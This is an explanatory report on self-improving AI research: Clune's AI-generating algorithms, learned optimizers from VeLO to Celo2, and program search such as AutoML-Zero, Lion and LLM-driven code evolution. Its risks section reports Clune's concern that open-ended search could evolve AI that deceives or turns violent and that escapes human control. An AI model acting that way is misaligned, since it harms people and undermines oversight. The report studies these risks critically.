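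In March 2023, Clune said on the podcast TalkRL that he had added a fourth pillar, pre-training on human data, to speed up the other three. His team at OpenAI had already tried this in the video game Minecraft, using a method called Video Pre-Training. Making a diamond pickaxe takes a person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions, and an agent that starts by acting at random has practically no chance of doing it. Online videos show people playing, but not which keys they pressed. The team therefore paid people to play while it recorded their actions, and trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The team used this network to label about 70,000 hours of YouTube video, then trained a second network on the labelled video to predict a player's next action. After further training with rewards for the intermediate steps, the second network could make the pickaxe.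 An agent given the same rewards without the videos learned almost nothing.

At MIT, Clune offered pre-training as his best practical answer to the need for a planet-sized computer. It reduces the computation required because evolution and human culture have already produced much of what the system would otherwise have to discover. It also makes the proposal less like biological evolution, its existence proof, which had no human record to learn from.

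Language models have since helped with a question Clune had left open, which is what the generator should aim for. In the lecture slides *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune explains that learning progress is not enough, because an agent can always memorise a few more digits of π, which counts as progress but soon stops being interesting. Hand-written measures of novelty have similar problems. An agent rewarded for new movements, for example, may just twitch endlessly. Clune's solution is to ask a language model which tasks are interesting, because it was trained on so much of what people have written on the subject. In a later version, the model also writes the code for new environments and for checking whether an agent has succeeded. Code can express any environment, a property that Clune had been looking for since 2019 and calls "Darwin Complete". It is less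 clear whether the model would recognise a task as interesting if no human had ever found anything like it interesting.

Clune has applied the same approach to designing agents. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a language model writes new agents as Python programs that organise calls to a language model. It stores the good or interesting ones in an archive, which it consults when writing the next. Some of these agents outperformed hand-designed ones on reasoning problems. The slides suggest improving the designing model's own program in the same way. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a related system, built with Clune's lab, that rewrites its own code.

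These changes make it easier to imagine improvements compounding. In the 2019 proposal, the outer loop could be an ordinary optimizer, which would not improve as its products did. If the outer loop uses a language model, a better model could improve the search, which might then help build the next model.

Clune now works on this commercially as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company said in its launch announcement that self-improving AI using open-ended algorithms "will" be the fastest path to superintelligence, a much firmer claim than the 2019 paper made. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) reports a more cautious forecast from Clune himself, who puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang,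 who wrote a Stanford dissertation on the subject, told Schlak in June 2026 that people still decided which code an AI should improve. Yang considered verification the main gap, because without a way to separate good results from bad ones, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round.

### The risks Clune sees

Clune wrote in 2019 that research on AI-GAs is more dangerous than the manual path because its aim is to start a runaway process, which might begin without warning. A given amount of computation could achieve little until somebody added the last missing ingredient, and that person might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first. He also worried about values, because people have less control over an AI that emerges from a search than over one they build piece by piece. If agents have to compete for survival,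 the search may favour deception and violence, and a researcher could create such incentives without realising it. Clune also raised the ethical concern that simulated agents might suffer, as animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence.

Starting from human data may reduce some of these risks. Clune suggested in 2019 that this approach could make the resulting AI better at understanding and communicating with people. However, human data also contains a lot of deception, and a long open-ended search could still end up far from its starting point.

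In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably. He believes that the benefits, such as curing diseases, outweigh the risks. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those working on it. Open-ended search can also help with safety directly, for example by finding many different prompts that make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses.

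The argument from inevitability is the weakest of these. Even if somebody is certain to build self-improving AI eventually, the timing matters, because a well-funded company may bring the date forward before safety methods are ready. Inevitability is a much better reason to work on making such systems safe than to build them sooner.

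## Learned optimizers from VeLO to Celo2

Optimizers are the most direct test of Clune's second pillar, learning the learning algorithm. An optimizer turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. AI companies run one at every step of training, so a better optimizer would lower the cost of almost everything they build. People still write the standard optimizers by hand, but since 2016 researchers have tried to replace them with small trained networks. They started with toy problems, later trained an optimizer with about ten times the compute used for GPT-3, and more recently trained one in a few hours on a single GPU.

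### A network in place of a formula

Plain gradient descent uses only the latest gradient, but most common optimizers also use earlier ones. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of gradients, which reduces noise. Adam keeps that average and a running average of the squared gradients. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

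Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put a network where the formula had been:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t\big(\nabla L(\theta_t), \phi\big)$$

Here g is the learned optimizer, and its own weights φ are the meta-parameters. It is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, and has two layers of 20 units. An LSTM that took in every gradient at once would have been enormous, so the same small LSTM is applied separately to each weight of the network being trained, with a separate memory for each. This also lets the optimizer train networks of any size.

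They meta-trained it on 100-step training runs of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. On new runs, it beat Adam and three other hand-designed optimizers whose step sizes they had tuned, and it stayed ahead when the runs lasted 200 steps. It also worked on networks with twice as many units or an extra layer. But it failed when they changed the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, from sigmoid to ReLU. Both functions are common, and Adam works with either.

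Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted their learned optimizer to be somewhat specialized. They cite a theorem that no algorithm for combinatorial problems beats random search when averaged over all such problems, so an optimizer can do better only by exploiting the structure of a particular class of problems. The difficulty is that training neural networks in general is a much wider class than training one network with sigmoid units.

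### Exploding gradients and short horizons

To improve φ by gradient descent, the outer loop has to know how a small change in φ would alter the loss at the end of the inner run. A change in φ alters the step at time k, which alters the weights that all the later steps start from. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL(\theta_K)}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{K}\frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \theta_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial \theta_k}{\partial \phi}$$

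The last factor is the direct effect of φ on step k. Each factor in the product is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the weights after one step depend on the weights before it. For the earliest steps, the product contains nearly K of these matrices. It explodes if the matrices mostly stretch vectors and vanishes if they mostly shrink them.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked this out for the simplest learned optimizer, in which φ is just the step size α. Each Jacobian is then I − αH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the bowl example from earlier, this is the number 1 − αc, and the whole derivative comes to −c²K(1 − αc)^(2K−1). With a step size of 0.6, it has these values:

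| | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow bowl (c = 1) | −0.0013 | −2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Steep bowl (c = 4) | 1,650 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The signs are right, since the shallow bowl would benefit from a larger step size and the steep one needs a smaller one. But the magnitudes are useless, because if an outer loop averaged the two, the shallow bowl would have no effect and the steep one would push the step size to an absurd value.

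In real networks, tiny changes in φ can also lead to quite different results. Metz and Maheswaranathan's group trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, using 100 step sizes between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs started out alike but ended at very different weights. The final loss as a function of φ therefore has cliffs, and the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away.

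The usual way to keep the product short is truncation. The outer loop cuts the run into windows and computes the gradient only within each window. Andrychowicz and colleagues used windows of 20 steps. But truncation biases the outer loop towards quick gains. On an even mix of the two bowls, the step size that gives the lowest final loss is about 0.26 for a one-step run and about 0.37 for a five-step run, and it approaches 0.4 for longer runs.

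Noise makes the bias far worse. A very small step size lowers the loss quickly because the weights stop bouncing around, while a larger one makes slow progress along shallow directions that shows up only after many more steps. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that meta-training picked step sizes too small by several orders of magnitude, even with a horizon of 100 steps. In one of the 2018 experiments by Metz's group, outer loops with short windows steadily worsened an Adam step size that had started close to the best value.

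### Evolution strategies

One remedy is to stop calculating the gradient through the run and estimate it from trials. An evolution strategy adds a random perturbation ε to φ, runs the inner loop with φ + ε and again with φ − ε, and compares the losses. With n pairs of runs and perturbations of typical size σ, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\phi+\epsilon_i)-L(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

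If φ + ε does better than φ − ε, the outer loop moves φ in the direction of ε. This needs no Jacobians, and averaging over perturbations smooths the cliffs. Metz's group combined these estimates with ordinary gradients through the smoothed loss, giving more weight to whichever had lower variance. The variance of the ordinary gradients was about five orders of magnitude lower than the evolution strategy's at the start of meta-training, but about twenty orders of magnitude higher later on. The resulting optimizer trained small image-recognition networks faster than tuned Adam in wall-clock time as well as in number of steps, but only on the kind of network used in meta-training.

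Each pair of perturbations requires two full inner runs, so researchers are tempted to truncate these runs too, but truncation brings back the bias. Suppose a perturbation in the first window pushes a run into a bad region, but the loss only rises in the third window. An ordinary evolution strategy with truncation would wrongly attribute that rise to the third window's perturbation.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, fixed this with a small change. Their method, PES, carries on each perturbed run from one window to the next and keeps a running sum ξ of all the perturbations that the run has received:

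$$\hat{g}^{\,\text{PES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi^{(i)}\,L^{(i)}_{\text{window}}$$

The loss in the third window is now attributed to the first perturbation as well as the third. Vicol and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss, so the outer loop can update φ after every window without favouring quick gains. However, the running sum becomes more random with every window, and because φ changes during a run, the weights partly reflect old versions of the optimizer. Small outer-loop steps reduce the second problem but slow meta-training.

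### VeLO

In November 2022, a Google team that again included Luke Metz tried to solve the generalization problem with scale. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) aimed for a single optimizer that would train almost any network without tuning. The team expected to get one by using enough compute and enough varied tasks, an approach that had worked for language models.

VeLO uses two levels of networks. A model's weights come in blocks called tensors, such as the weight matrix of one layer. For each tensor, an LSTM with 512 units takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of the run completed. It outputs the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units, which computes the step for each individual weight. The LSTM can be much larger than the tiny network because it runs once per tensor rather than once per weight.

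The team generated training tasks by randomly combining model types, datasets, loss functions and sizes. Some tasks involved training other learned optimizers. The team scored each run by its final training loss and used evolution strategies on complete runs, which avoids truncation bias but takes a lot of compute. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips and used around 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

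On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO reportedly trained models faster than Adam with a tuned step size on every task. On about half of them, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss, and on 14% more than sixteen times as many. On over 85% of the tasks, one run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam. VeLO also learned to use some of the same techniques as engineers, such as raising the step size quickly at the start of a run and lowering it gradually afterwards, although nobody had programmed that schedule into it.

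Metz and colleagues reported several cases where VeLO failed. It fell behind tuned optimizers on models above roughly 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than Adafactor, an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even though VeLO processed four times as much data per step. Its performance worsened as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. It also did poorly when continuing a finished run, because all its meta-training runs had started from random weights. On one reinforcement learning task, the simulated four-legged robot it was training learned only to stand still. Very few of the meta-training tasks used models even 5% as large as a 500-million-parameter model, so these are mostly failures of meta-generalization.

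### The re-evaluation

If the speedups held for everyone, VeLO would eventually save as much compute as its training used. Rezk and colleagues tested the speedups in 2023 on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. The tasks were predicting clicks on adverts (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), recognising images (ImageNet) and predicting the properties of molecules (OGBG). They measured how long each optimizer took to reach a fixed target, and how low the loss was after a fixed number of steps.

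VeLO was supposed to have no settings to tune, but the user has to specify in advance how many steps the run will last, and this number strongly affected the results. When Rezk and colleagues entered the number of steps that would fill the time limit, VeLO reached the training-loss target on OGBG but not on Criteo. When they entered 75% of that number, it reached the target on Criteo but not on OGBG. It missed the targets on FastMRI and ImageNet either way. The smaller number makes VeLO optimize for a shorter run, which may give a worse result.

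The training losses after a fixed number of steps also show no general advantage:

| Task | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1225 | 0.1220 | 0.1229 |
| FastMRI | 0.2702 | 0.2750 | 0.2804 |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 | 0.0470 | 0.1046 |
| OGBG | 0.0165 | 0.0197 | 0.0153 |

VeLO came first only on OGBG, although it had the lowest loss on held-out images on ImageNet. The result is more damaging because Rezk and colleagues had not tuned the hand-designed optimizers. They also found that VeLO reduced the training loss no faster than those optimizers did. They suspect that the 83-task benchmark was too similar to the meta-training tasks, and that Metz and colleagues had compared VeLO with too few other optimizers on the harder tasks.

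Four tasks can't establish that VeLO is worse than Adam in general. Optimizer rankings also depend on the details of the test. Metz and colleagues had found VeLO behind Adam on only one MLCommons task, OGBG, yet here VeLO beat Adam on it. But a general-purpose optimizer whose training used ten times GPT-3's compute needed a clear and repeatable advantage on new tasks, and VeLO didn't show one on these four.

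### Celo2

Later researchers left less for the outer loop to learn. Celo (2025) reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours but still learned its own step-size schedule, which Moudgil and colleagues blame for its failure on large tasks. In February 2026 they published its successor, Celo2, which learns only the direction of each step. Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, about 650,000 times less than VeLO's if a TPU-hour and a GPU-hour count as equal.

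Celo2 learned on tiny practice tasks, training small networks to classify 8×8-pixel versions of images from four standard datasets. The outer loop used PES with 50-step windows on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. To make these tasks more varied, Moudgil and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000.

Celo2 borrows an important part from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024 that has become the main rival to Adam. Muon treats the step for a layer as a matrix, because that is what the layer's weights are. Such a matrix usually has a few strong directions, which dominate the step, and many weak ones. Muon takes the running average of the gradients and orthogonalizes it, meaning that it makes all the directions about equally strong. It does so with five rounds of a calculation known as a Newton–Schulz iteration, which changes the strength s of each direction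 like this:

$$s \;\rightarrow\; 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

After five rounds, a direction with strength 1 ends at about 0.70, and one with strength 0.1 at about 0.71. The weak direction, which may carry information from rare examples, now counts about as much as the strong one.

A step of Celo2 for one weight matrix goes as follows:

1. A tiny network with two hidden layers of eight units takes in each weight, its gradient and several running averages, and outputs a raw step.
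2. The Newton–Schulz iteration orthogonalizes the matrix of raw steps.
3. Celo2 divides the result by its root-mean-square size, so that the step always has the same overall size.
4. It multiplies this by the step size that the user has chosen, and also shrinks the weights slightly, which is called weight decay.

Adam still handles some of the parameters, such as the table that turns words into numbers.

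Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 on language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest task was about a million times the size of the practice tasks. Celo2 trained all three models stably and beat a well-tuned AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for language models. VeLO failed on the largest model. Celo2 also beat AdamW and VeLO at training an image-recognition model for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as its longest practice run, and roughly matched AdamW on three Atari games. It therefore handles new tasks much better than VeLO did.

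Celo2 compares less favourably with Muon. Moudgil and colleagues compared the two only on the 124-million-parameter model, where Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.36785 and Muon with 3.35636. When they gave Celo2 a scaling factor of 0.2, taken from a version of Muon used for the Kimi language models, its loss fell to 3.35588, which is 0.0005 better than Muon and practically a tie. With this factor, Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of the learned network instead of momentum. In this test, the learned part was therefore about as good as a plain running average, and it required more memory.

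The parts of Celo2 that people designed by hand had large effects. In tests on the 30-million-parameter model, a simpler version without orthogonalization reached a loss of 3.812. Removing output normalization raised the loss to 3.961, and removing the random rescaling of the practice tasks raised it to 4.417. Letting the network choose the size of each step as well as its direction raised the loss to 3.900. People also supplied the schedule, which raises the step size at the start of a run and then gradually lowers it to zero, and tuned the peak step size for each task. The best peak for the 1.3-billion-parameter model was about a twentieth of that for the smallest model.

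Moudgil and colleagues chose the size of the tiny network and other details by testing which worked best on language modelling. Meta-training used only 8×8 images, but these choices acted as a second outer loop that fitted the design to language data. The figure of 4.5 GPU-hours covers one meta-training run and leaves out these trials. That run is still short enough that a small improvement in the user's own training would make up for it. The optimizer adds more computing time in use, because orthogonalization makes each training step take about 1.3 times as long. The simpler version avoids this and runs as fast as Adam.

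### Results since Celo2

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (July 2026) report the strongest newer result in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. They noticed that meta-training wastes much of its compute on the first few steps of each run, which the optimizer soon handles well, while the failures occur later. Their method, ELO, saves the state of a run at the point where its loss was lowest, and starts 80% of new runs from a saved state. On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because the untrained optimizer faced the hardest parts of runs too early. ELO therefore first trains the optimizer to imitate an expert optimizer, then gradually shifts the goal from copying the expert's steps to lowering the loss. Muon was the best expert for the Celo2 design.

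After less than seven GPU-hours of this, the new version of Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon was ahead again. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. They think larger-scale meta-training will be crucial, but did not have the compute to try it. VeLO's results suggest that scale alone may not be enough, though VeLO lacked the normalization that has since made learned optimizers more stable.

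ELO also shows how little these gains have compounded so far. Its outer loop runs on AdamW and its teacher is Muon, both designed by people. The huge drop in meta-training compute from VeLO to Celo2 likewise came from researchers simplifying the design. A learned optimizer could in principle speed up the meta-training of its successor, and VeLO's meta-training included tasks of that kind, but none of the later systems needs less compute because of an earlier learned optimizer.

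*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) describes a system that took even less compute to train. Its network has about 37,000 parameters and was trained in 0.87 GPU-hours. It stores averages of the gradients over different stretches of the past and sets how much each contributes to the next step. It reached a loss of 3.463 on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, against 3.810 for Adam, and 4.250 against 4.268 on GPT-Tiny. But Choi and colleagues ran Adam with its default settings on every task. Each step on GPT-Tiny also took 2.3 times as long as with Adam, so the 0.4% lead in loss there would probably disappear if Adam had the same amount of time.

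Few people use learned optimizers in practice. *PyLO* (Janson, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes VeLO as "seldom used", partly because of software. VeLO runs on the JAX framework, whereas about 70% of the machine-learning community uses PyTorch. A straightforward PyTorch version was also very slow, because it had to run a small network for every weight at every step. Janson and colleagues wrote specialised GPU code that raised VeLO's speed on one image model from about 50 to 191 images per second. They also found that adding hand-designed schedules and weight decay could substantially improve learned optimizers.

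Better software removes one obstacle, but companies that train frontier models would also need evidence at their own scale, and none of these papers reports a frontier training run that used a learned optimizer. Moudgil and colleagues hope that developers will eventually be able to use their work directly to train foundation models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size at which anyone has compared their optimizer with Muon, Muon is still the better choice.

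## Architectures and learning rules found by program search

VeLO and Celo2 are trained networks, and nobody can tell from their weights what rule they follow. An outer loop can instead search over programs or network designs, which produces a few lines of code or a diagram that people can read and simplify. Gradient descent cannot easily improve a program, because an instruction can't be changed by a small amount. Most of these searches therefore make random changes and keep the ones that help. They can only find programs in their search space, the set that can be built from the designers' building blocks.

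### Evolving the delta rule

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, ran an early search of this kind, before becoming known as a philosopher of mind. The learners were tiny networks with one layer and one output. Each candidate rule was a formula for changing a weight w, given the input a, the network's output o and the correct output t:

$$\Delta w = k_0\,(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10} ot)$$

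A genome of 35 bits encoded the eleven numbers k. A genetic algorithm started with 40 random genomes and used each rule to train fresh networks on 20 tasks, such as detecting whether the fifth input was on. Better rules had more offspring, with some mutation and recombination. After 1,000 generations, ten runs had produced rules that scored between 79% and 98%, where 50% is chance. About a fifth of all runs found the delta rule, which engineers already knew:

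$$\Delta w = 4a\,(t - o)$$

It changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that contributed to it.

Chalmers also varied the number of tasks. Rules evolved on a single task scored about 90% on that task but only 53% on new ones. With about ten tasks, scores on new tasks came close to scores on the old ones, and with 20 the rules scored 91.9% on new tasks and 92.3% on old ones. When there is only one task, a rule can succeed by pushing the weights towards that task's solution, much as an innate ability develops, but with more tasks it has to learn from the examples. The new tasks were of the same simple kind as the old ones, so this was an easy test of meta-generalization.

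Chalmers chose the formula's terms so that it could express the delta rule, which he knew worked on such networks. Evolving backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in networks with several layers, would have needed a much more complex encoding or one designed in advance to allow it.

### AutoML-Zero

Thirty years later, a Google team tried to leave much more to the search. The programs that Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved in *AutoML-Zero* have three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer, and Learn changes the memory after seeing the correct answer. All three start empty, and the search then repeats one cycle:

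1. It removes the oldest program from the population.
2. It picks a few programs at random, typically ten, and copies the best of them.
3. It mutates the copy by adding or deleting an instruction, changing an instruction's inputs, or rewriting a whole function at random.
4. It trains the new program briefly on small tasks, scores it on examples it has not trained on, and adds it to the population.

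Most of the tasks were to tell apart two kinds of object in heavily reduced images. The tasks were so small that one processor core could test thousands of programs a second. The designers chose 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as sines, averages and products of vectors. They excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, but the experiment was set up to make this easier. Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each function to match the known solution. They generated the data with a random network of the same type. With one task, the evolved program contained that network's weights, but with many tasks, such as 100, each with different weights, it contained working code for backpropagation.

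With the larger set of operations, 13 of 20 experiments produced a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of objects. On full-size images, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network tuned with the same total compute. The program used several known techniques, such as averaging weights during training. But a two-layer network was a weak baseline in 2020. The search space couldn't express convolutions, which are crucial in stronger image-recognition systems, and it allowed only one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that work on batches.

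The programs also adapted to the conditions of the search. When training was short, all 30 experiments evolved a step size that shrank over time, but only 3 of 30 did so when training was ten times longer. To save time, Real and colleagues started these experiments from the backpropagation network that their earlier search had found. This is a weak form of compounding, because the later searches did not have to find that network again but their search method did not improve.

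### Temporal-difference learning and Lion

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same cycle to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent has a network Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The goal of the search was a loss function to train this network. The building blocks included ready-made neural networks and a maximum over a list, so they were much higher-level than AutoML-Zero's.

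Starting from random programs, with two training problems (balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft), the search rediscovered the loss used in temporal-difference learning:

$$L = \Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big]\Big)^2$$

The estimate for the current situation should match the reward r just received plus the best estimate for the next situation s′. An older copy of the network supplies that second estimate, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. When the pole was the only training problem, the search found the same formula without γ. As in Chalmers's experiment, less varied tasks produced a less general rule.

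Co-Reyes and colleagues searched for reinforcement learning algorithms both from scratch and starting from DQN, a standard algorithm. In a comparison on five environments, starting from DQN raised the final training score by 40% over starting from scratch. One search that started from DQN found a variant that adds 0.1·Q(s, a) to the loss, which discourages overly optimistic estimates. That search used only simple grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, but the variant also beat DQN's published scores on all four Atari games reported. On Road Runner, it scored about 65,500, compared with 39,500 for DQN. The search ran on 300 CPUs for about three days and tested around 20,000 programs.

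The most widely used product of program search is probably Lion, an optimizer that Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They chose 45 mathematical functions for the programs to use and started the population from AdamW. The search used about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's total if all TPUs are treated as equal.

Each test run took up to 20 minutes on one chip, but the intended uses can be more than 10,000 times larger. Programs often overfitted to the small tasks. Their scores kept rising during the search while their performance on tasks 500 times larger got worse. In half of 50 searches, this overfitting began early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger. If a program beat the baseline there, they tested it on tasks 100 times larger.

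The program they selected contained some clutter, including an arcsine that made no difference and a hyperbolic cosine whose result was never used. They removed these by hand and noticed that three of the remaining lines only took the sign of a number. What was left is Lion:

$$u = \operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(u + \lambda\theta)$$

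Here g is the gradient, m is its running average and λ is the strength of weight decay. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount α. Lion stores one running average instead of Adam's two, and Lion's steps are usually 2–15% faster. Nobody could have simplified VeLO in this way. Earlier optimizers also used the sign of the gradient, but Lion combines it with two different averaging rates. A later evolutionary search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found sign-based updates, although it kept some of Adam's terms.

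Chen and colleagues reported that Lion reduced the compute for training some image models by up to five times, but in their largest language-model experiments it had the same loss as Adafactor. Independent tests on language models also found little advantage. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and Lion with equal care on models of up to about 500 million parameters. Lion was at most 5% slower, measured by the data it needed, but its disadvantage grew with model size. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) found that Lion used the fewest GPU-hours, while AdamW produced the best results on downstream tasks.

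If Lion saved 5% of computing time with no loss of quality, it would recover the time spent on the search after 60,000 chip-days of training, or a month on 2,000 chips. But needing 5% more data would cancel that saving, so for language models Lion's more dependable benefit is that it uses less memory. Lion has still found more practical use than the learned optimizers, since Google uses it to train a model that predicts clicks on search adverts.

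### Neural architecture search

Searches for network designs began to attract attention several years before Lion. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a controller network generates a description of another network layer by layer. The system then trains the second network and rewards the controller according to the second network's accuracy.

For each layer, the controller chose the size and number of filters, the small patterns that the layer detects, from short lists that Zoph and Le had written. It also chose which earlier layers to connect. Even without the connections, these lists allow about 10²⁷ networks with 15 layers. The search trained 12,800 networks, up to 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. A hand-designed network with a similar layout had a rate of 3.74%, or nine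 more errors on the 10,000 test images, and another version of that network had a rate of 3.46%. Zoph and Le had copied their training settings from the paper on the 3.74% network.

Surveys disagree on how long this took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks and *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days, so the total was between about 11,000 and 22,000 GPU-days. Later methods stopped unpromising runs early or let candidate networks share one set of weights. Real and colleagues report that within about two years, comparable searches needed one GPU instead of hundreds. As with the drop from VeLO to Celo2, these reductions came from people's work and not from the networks that the searches had found.

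Researchers then asked how much the search itself was adding. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random from a standard search space and stopped the weak ones early. This gave an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 2.89% reported for ENAS, a leading search method. Another method, DARTS, still did better, but when the random designs shared weights, random search about matched it on images and set a record for architecture search on a small language benchmark. They also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none provided enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

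*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) helps explain why random search came so close. More than 200 designs from the DARTS search space scored within one percentage point of each other after full training. The training method mattered much more than the choice of design, and so did the overall layout, which people had fixed by hand. People had also filled the space with layers that already worked, so there were few bad designs for a clever search to avoid.

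Random search does badly in spaces that contain less human knowledge. Even after restricting the operations, Real and colleagues found only one acceptable program in ten million for linear regression, one of the simplest tasks in machine learning. Chen and colleagues tested two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW. Evolution is worth using in such spaces, but people also helped it by starting it from AdamW or DQN.

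### Language models as a source of programs

A language model trained on large amounts of code and many research papers can suggest more sensible changes than random mutation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm. One was to train a neural network to serve as the rule, the approach also used for DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule learned from experience. Others trained a second network to imitate the first, or fitted a readable formula to its outputs. The last was to give a language model a hand-written algorithm, ask it for new code, and report back how each attempt performed.

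The language model needed only tens of attempts, whereas one Lion search evaluated tens of thousands of programs. When the language model started from PPO, a standard algorithm, its versions of PPO did worse than the trained network in the training environments but did best in new ones. It also produced the best simple optimizer in both settings. Its successful algorithms tended to stay close to the ones it started from, and one of the best was nearly identical to Adam. In another case, Goldie and colleagues could not use the language model because no suitable hand-written algorithm existed.

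The language model and the fitted formulas both failed badly for an optimizer with about 20 inputs, such as how long training has lasted and how many units have stopped responding. Many of the language model's programs produced errors, and the fitted formulas had already performed poorly with eight inputs. Only the trained networks worked with all 20. Goldie and colleagues left out direct evolution of programs, the method used in the Lion search, because it would have taken too many reinforcement learning runs.

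They ran each method only once per setting, and the language model's optimizers benefited from a learning rate tuned for each test environment. The model was OpenAI's o3-mini, and today's much stronger models may not share its failure with many inputs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports larger gains from letting language models evolve whole reinforcement learning algorithms. On 17 control tasks, the evolved algorithms beat the paper's own version of SAC, a common hand-designed algorithm, by a median of 39.8%. Scores rose by only about 1% on some tasks but more than doubled on others. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, but the spread was about as large.

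Some of the success may again be due to the search space rather than the search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code-evolving system, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A version that also showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the better ones, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

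*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reported that choosing parents by their scores beat random search at packing circles into a square. But ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for that problem contains expert hints. Gideoni and colleagues report that it found its best-known packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. Independent samples from a language model are also very different from the random programs in the Lion experiment, because the model has already learned from human code which programs are likely to work.

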